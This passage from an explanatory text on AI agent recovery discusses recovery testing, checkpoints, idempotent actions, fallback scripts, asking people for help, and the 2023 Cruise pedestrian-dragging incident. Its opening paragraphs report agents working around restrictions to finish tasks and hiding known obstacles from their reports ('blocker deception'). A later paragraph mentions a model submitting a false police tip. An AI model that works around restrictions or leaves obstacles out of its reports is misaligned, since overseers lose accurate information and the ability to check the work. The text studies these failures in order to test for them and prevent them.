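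If a test counts only completed tasks, an agent that gets around a restriction may look very good at recovery, because it met an obstacle and found another way to finish. Recovery tests therefore need some tasks that the agent has no permitted way to complete, where the correct result is to stop and explain why.

An agent can also leave an obstacle it knows about out of its report. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) calls this "blocker deception" and reports that the GPT-6.2 models were more likely to do it than GPT-6 Astra in two tests, although they performed about the same on most of OpenAI's alignment evaluations. If an agent works around a missing file and doesn't mention it, nobody knows that the result needs checking, and a person who takes over later starts with a wrong idea of the current state.

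Poor coverage in training may cause both behaviors, but this has not been established. If developers keep only the runs that complete their task, they throw away most examples of an agent stopping correctly. But an agent could have practiced stopping many times and still work around restrictions because its training rewarded completing tasks more than stopping. To help separate these explanations, an experiment could add examples of correct stops without changing the reward, then test the agent on different kinds of obstacles. If the agent still worked around them, more examples would probably not be enough.

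### Undo, fixed fallbacks and stopping to ask

Testing can show that a policy recovers badly from certain states, but someone still has to decide what the system should do in them. Three common measures make the system rely less on the policy's own recovery.

For software agents, the easiest way to recover is often to undo. The system saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the files or database, before a risky step so that it can restore it later. In terms of the recoverability constant u, this turns some errors that would ruin the rest of the run into errors that lose only the work done since the checkpoint. Ordinary software should restore the checkpoint, because agents often fail when they try to restore an earlier state themselves. The system also has to keep copies long enough for errors to surface. Errors in Hu, Li and colleagues' desktop tasks typically took 17 steps to surface, so a system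 that kept only the last ten copies would often have no clean one left.

Restoring a saved copy only undoes changes within the system that saved it. In one of Anthropic's cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, and restoring a checkpoint on Anthropic's computers would not have withdrawn it. Emails and payments have the same problem. Engineers can make some external actions *idempotent*, so that repeating them has no further effect. For example, a payment service might recognize a repeated order by its number and charge the customer only once. This makes it safe to retry after a timeout, but it doesn't correct a payment of the wrong amount. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026), a fault-injection study of agents' tool actions, makes the same distinction in its title.

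A simple hand-written fallback, such as a script that restores the backup, doesn't depend on scarce training data. Reviewers can read exactly what it will do, and engineers can run it hundreds of times in advance. In the database example, approval of that branch would be much more informative if such a script replaced the agent's improvised restoration. A separately trained recovery policy, like the one that gets the ANYmal robot back on its feet, can handle more varied states than a script, but reviewers can't check it by reading it.

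Hand-written fallbacks also fail when nobody tests them. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) examined failures in five widely used data systems. They traced 92 percent of the catastrophic failures to incorrect handling of errors that the software had explicitly reported. Simple tests of the error-handling code could have exposed the underlying fault in 58 percent of the catastrophic failures. People wrote this code, so training data did not cause the faults, but like a policy's recovery behavior, the code had rarely run before it was needed.

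Stopping to ask a person requires the least recovery skill, since the agent only has to notice the problem and leave things as they are. However, it requires a state that stays safe while the agent waits, a person who gets accurate information, and a low rate of false alarms. Suppose an agent had the detection rates from *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* and stopped whenever it believed there was a problem. If a tool returned an error in 1 of 100 tasks, only about 3 percent of the agent's questions would concern an actual fault. A person who answers 97 needless questions out of 100 will probably start approving them without looking. Asking works better when the agent does it before particular actions that can't be undone, such as submitting a form or sending money.

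### The Cruise collision

A collision in San Francisco on October 2, 2023 shows the value of stopping and how much stopping depends on judging the state correctly. A human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, which braked but hit her. After a brief stop, the Cruise car began to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (six meters).

According to the recall report that Cruise filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration in November 2023, the collision detection software misclassified the impact as a side impact. It therefore commanded the car to pull over, which is often a good response to a collision, instead of remaining stationary. The engineering firm Exponent, which investigated the technical causes for Cruise, found that the pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to one of the car's side cameras from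 the impact to the final stop. The car's software did not correctly identify them or keep track of her.

The car's estimate of its state was wrong, so training it to pull over better would not have helped. Replacing the learned maneuver with a hand-written one would not have helped either, if the same wrong classification had triggered it. A reviewer who read "after a minor side collision, pull over" in a list of fallbacks would probably have approved it.

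The car should have stayed put and asked for help. A person looking at the side camera images might have seen the woman under the car, and even if no one had answered, the stationary car would not have dragged her. Cruise responded with a software update that keeps the car stationary after such a collision. Waiting is a sensible default for a car that has just hit something it can't identify on a city street, where a blocked lane usually just delays other drivers. Waiting is riskier on a freeway, so the default needs to depend on the road and on how likely a person is to be nearby.

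Ordinary driving was very unlikely to reveal the problem. Cruise estimated in the recall report that, without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, showing that such an event happens less than once in 10 million miles takes about 30 million miles without one. Engineers could have tested the car's decision after the impact with far less driving, by starting a simulation with a person lying under a stopped car or by using a dummy on a closed track. But someone would first have had to think of that situation, and then test whether the car detected it.
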